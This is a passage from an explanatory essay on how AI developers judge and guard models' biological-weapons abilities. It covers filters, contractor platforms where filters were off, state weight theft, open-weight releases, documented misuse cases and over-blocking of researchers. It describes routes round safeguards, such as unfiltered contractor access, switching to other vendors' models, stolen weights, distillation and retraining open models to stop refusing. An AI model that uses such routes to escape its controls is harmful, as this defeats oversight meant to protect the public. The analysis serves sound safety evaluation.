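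Anthropic was even more cautious with Mythos 5, which it judged to be below CB-2 but thought might already replace world-class experts in a few areas. It therefore added filters to Fable 5, the version for the general public, to guard against misuse for novel weapons. When these filters detect advanced biology, a weaker Claude Opus model answers instead. Only vetted users can access the full biological ability.

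These protections make the mild CB-2 verdict less alarming for the public, because a wrong verdict alone would not leave Fable 5 unprotected.

### What the verdict still decides

A verdict may seem to matter little if the developer will protect the model either way. Anthropic says that once it has the necessary protections, it may analyze less closely whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the question is then "less load-bearing" for its overall view of the risk. This is reasonable as long as the protections are in place, work, and would be enough whether or not the model has crossed the threshold.

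The verdict still determines which models go without protection. In September 2025, Anthropic applied its filters only to the Opus 4 family, because those were the only models it could not clear. Sonnet 4 had no filters, so its safety depended entirely on the judgment that it was too weak to need them.

A verdict that a model has crossed a threshold can also turn a voluntary protection into an obligation. Without that verdict, a developer that adds filters can later loosen them without having to explain why its framework allows it. Anthropic may have good reasons to loosen Fable 5's filters, but an outsider who wants the company to keep them would have a stronger case if Anthropic had declared the model to be over CB-2.

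OpenAI requires safeguards to cover development as well as release only when the verdict is Critical. After finding that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI tightened its internal controls with stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring of everything the model does in internal use. A High verdict in biology would not have required these controls. Mistakenly rating a model below Critical could therefore leave a company's own staff and computers less protected, even if the public version has excellent filters.

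### Contractors and internal use

Filters lower the risk only where a developer runs them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that it had not run its biological filters on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with the filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges.

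The filters would have stopped none of these contractors' attempts, because a setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging. Without logs, Anthropic could have found misuse only by going back to the raw transcripts. Outside companies had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many of these companies could not have screened out even the kind of attacker that CB-1 concerns. It thought such a person could probably have got a job testing its models for dangerous answers.

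Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The review makes widespread misuse unlikely, but it could have missed an attacker who had taken a job as a safety tester. That attacker's transcripts would have been among the 378 that came from safety testing. Staff read only 30 of those, so they would have had about an 8% chance of reading a single transcript the attacker left there. Anthropic also pointed out that most of the conversations were short, which is reassuring if an attacker needs help for weeks.

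In a separate incident, a few contractors gained access to models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which was available to them without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the gap the day it found out.

Neither incident is known to have helped anyone make a weapon. They matter for this defense because Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms when it judged the risk from its models in February 2026 to be very low. It has since changed that assessment to low. The filters may have worked as well as Anthropic believed where it ran them, but it was not running them everywhere it thought it was. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that similar gaps remain undiscovered.

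thezvi likewise considered this the right lesson, since someone who claims to have got around a developer's filters may have found a route where the filters never ran. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the failure. Other developers also employ contractors and also need unfiltered models for testing, so they could have the same problem.

### Attackers with the resources of a state

Some users have permission to work without filters because their research requires it. In May 2025, Anthropic said it vetted these users by hand, checking whether their organizations were legitimate, complied with its policies and kept information secure. It considered an attacker unlikely to exploit these exemptions or steal the model's weights, the files that contain everything the model has learned. Someone who had the weights could run the model without Anthropic's filters, monitors or account checks.

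Anthropic was less confident about Mythos 5. It wrote that a determined attempt by a sophisticated, well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think that states were prioritizing this, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market. According to thezvi, Anthropic still considers attacks by nation-states outside the scope of its security standard.

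The defense has a serious weakness for novel weapons, because safeguards offer the least protection against some of the attackers who matter most for CB-2. Filters are a large obstacle for the people CB-1 covers, who have a basic technical background. But CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams, and those with the most resources are the most able to steal a model or obtain access under a false pretext.

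Anthropic has estimated how likely such an attack is. Its August report, as quoted by thezvi, has three steps for each potential attacker:

- The chance of an attempt is 1% to 10%.
- The chance that an attempt produces something much worse than Covid is 1% to 10%.
- The chance that someone then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, is 5% to 20% per decade.

Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for one attacker. Anthropic's overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is consistent with about ten such attackers. The estimate resembles the formula for residual risk but has no separate factor for safeguards.

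Mowshowitz thought the estimated chance of an attempt was too low for a large nation that expected to succeed. The chance of success should also depend on how much the model helps, so a single range cannot stay correct as models improve. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Those states may already be making an attempt of some kind.

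Even a small probability can mean a large expected loss. Anthropic calculates that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as Covid could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. It also thinks a novel weapon could be at least ten times as damaging as Covid. The top of its probability range, 1 in 50 per decade, is about 0.2% a year. Ten times the damage at a fifth of the probability gives twice the expected loss, which is still hundreds of billions of dollars a year. AI would account for only part of this, and the bottom of the range is 400 times lower. But calling the risk "low" describes only its probability, and whether the risk is acceptable also depends on the harm.

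### Openly released weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, so security against theft no longer lowers the risk. The developer also cannot check accounts, run filters on other people's computers or withdraw the model later, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing. The developer therefore cannot use this defense and has to justify the release by its verdict about the model's abilities.

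OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, having concluded that the model was below the High threshold. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, questioned that verdict in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*. He thought that OpenAI had done a reasonable job of testing and presenting its results, but that the tests did not rule out High. He put the chance that people will later regard the model as having met the threshold at about 25%, compared with 35% for o3.

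Greenblatt therefore thought OpenAI was probably right about both models. But a 25% chance of error has different consequences for each. OpenAI could have added filters to o3 if it had changed its mind, whereas it could do nothing about copies of gpt-oss-120b that people had already downloaded.

Greenblatt also guessed that the release would cause about 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism in expectation, which is an average over possible outcomes. A 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills two million people, for instance, gives 2,000 expected deaths, even though most likely nobody would die. Greenblatt did not derive the number, so it is best read as one informed person's rough sense of the scale.

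Greenblatt nevertheless tentatively supported the release, expecting it to save more lives in the long run. One benefit is that safety researchers can study a model much more thoroughly when they have its weights. People who agree about the model's ability can still disagree about the release, because they have to weigh a harm that might never happen against a benefit that is just as hard to measure.

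The tests gave fairly strong evidence that gpt-oss-120b was not much more helpful for biological weapons than other models that anyone could download. Greenblatt considered this relevant but insufficient. As with Meta's Code World Model, the comparison does not show how dangerous the models are in absolute terms.

One person who replied to the post thought the model posed almost no risk, because its developers had trained it to do well on public tests and it performed much worse on unfamiliar ones. Another, who had worked in a wet lab, thought existing tests could not show how dangerous any such model was, because they leave out hands-on skills. If the first reply is right, OpenAI's verdict was correct even though its tests overstated the model's abilities.

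Filtering the training data is one protection that survives the release of the weights. OpenAI said it had removed some hazardous material from the model's training data, which is meant to reduce the ability itself. Greenblatt saw no sign that this had lowered the model's biology scores, even in virology, where it should have mattered most, but he still gave a 40% chance that it had a large effect. Another respondent pointed out that OpenAI had not said how much data it removed or how. Any effect from filtering would lower the chance of success in the formula, so a developer can properly cite it in support of a verdict about ability.

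### Anthropic's account of biological misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, presents evidence of what people had tried to do with the company's models, including five cases from biology. Anthropic believed it was the first private company to share such evidence publicly. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions and did not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

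| Research | What the filters did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more harmful, with work planned at a military institute | Blocked a grant application | Later help with editing research documents |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the work off stronger models | Study design, data analysis and editing, by two weak models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immune defenses | Did not block it | A complete grant application in about an hour |
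| Cataloging and improving venom toxins, with new painkillers as a stated goal | Mostly did not block it | Help with building the catalog and design software |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research program | Mostly did not block it | Help with the design work and progress reports |

All five cases are dual-use research, meaning the same work could lead to a medicine or a weapon. Anthropic took them as evidence that state-linked scientists were getting around its access controls to do such work, not that Claude was about to help someone carry out an attack. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

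In the first two cases, the filters worked as Anthropic intended. But the operator behind the chikungunya request, who ran an AI service for dozens of researchers, sent other companies' models the requests that Claude would refuse. The operator also returned within days of Anthropic banning the accounts. When users can switch models like this, the benefit of Anthropic's filters depends on how much worse the next best model is.

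In the bird flu case, the next best models were Anthropic's own. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released without the stronger protections in May 2025. Anthropic estimated that the models gave mostly clerical help, partly because it knew they could not do expert-level biology. That reassurance depends on Anthropic's verdict about the models' ability, since the filters did not stop the researcher's work on them. Whenever Fable 5 hands a question to a weaker model, the reassurance likewise depends on the verdict about that model's ability.

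In the other three cases, the filters mostly did what Anthropic had designed them to do, which was to keep novices from making known weapons. The work on toxins concerned new compounds, and the grant application on orthopoxviruses was about weakening a virus. Anthropic concluded that no filter can reliably detect an expert's intent, and that advanced biology can be offered safely only through programs for trusted users. But the people in these cases were working scientists, several with state support, so a vetting program would have to do more than confirm that an applicant is a real biologist at a real institution.

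None of the biological cases involved Fable or Mythos. This may mean the stronger safeguards worked, though Anthropic can report only the misuse it has detected. It also found Chinese AI companies training their own models on Claude's answers. According to its research, a model trained this way can acquire dangerous abilities but does not inherit Claude's safeguards.

### The cost to legitimate researchers

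Safeguards also block people who have good reasons to ask. Medical researchers routinely work with dangerous material. They have to grow a virus to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from a component of snake venom.

Because attackers are rare, most of the requests that a filter blocks will be harmless even if the filter is accurate. Suppose that 100 of a million biology questions come from attackers, and that a filter blocks 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It would block 95 dangerous questions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the blocked questions would be harmless.

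Anthropic accepted an extreme version of this drawback when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It said the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the filter so that about 85% fewer biology questions went to a weaker model. The change mainly helped with everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic admitted that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

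These drawbacks are another reason a developer still needs an accurate verdict. Taking a useful tool away from researchers may be well justified if the model can help someone make a weapon, but it makes nobody safer if the model can't. A developer that stops investigating the model's ability once the filters are on won't know which is true, and will have no good basis for deciding when to loosen them.

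Both companies offer vetted scientists a way around the restrictions. The page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a verification program through which life scientists can apply for advanced abilities. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. It offers a less restricted version of its services, but only to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company.
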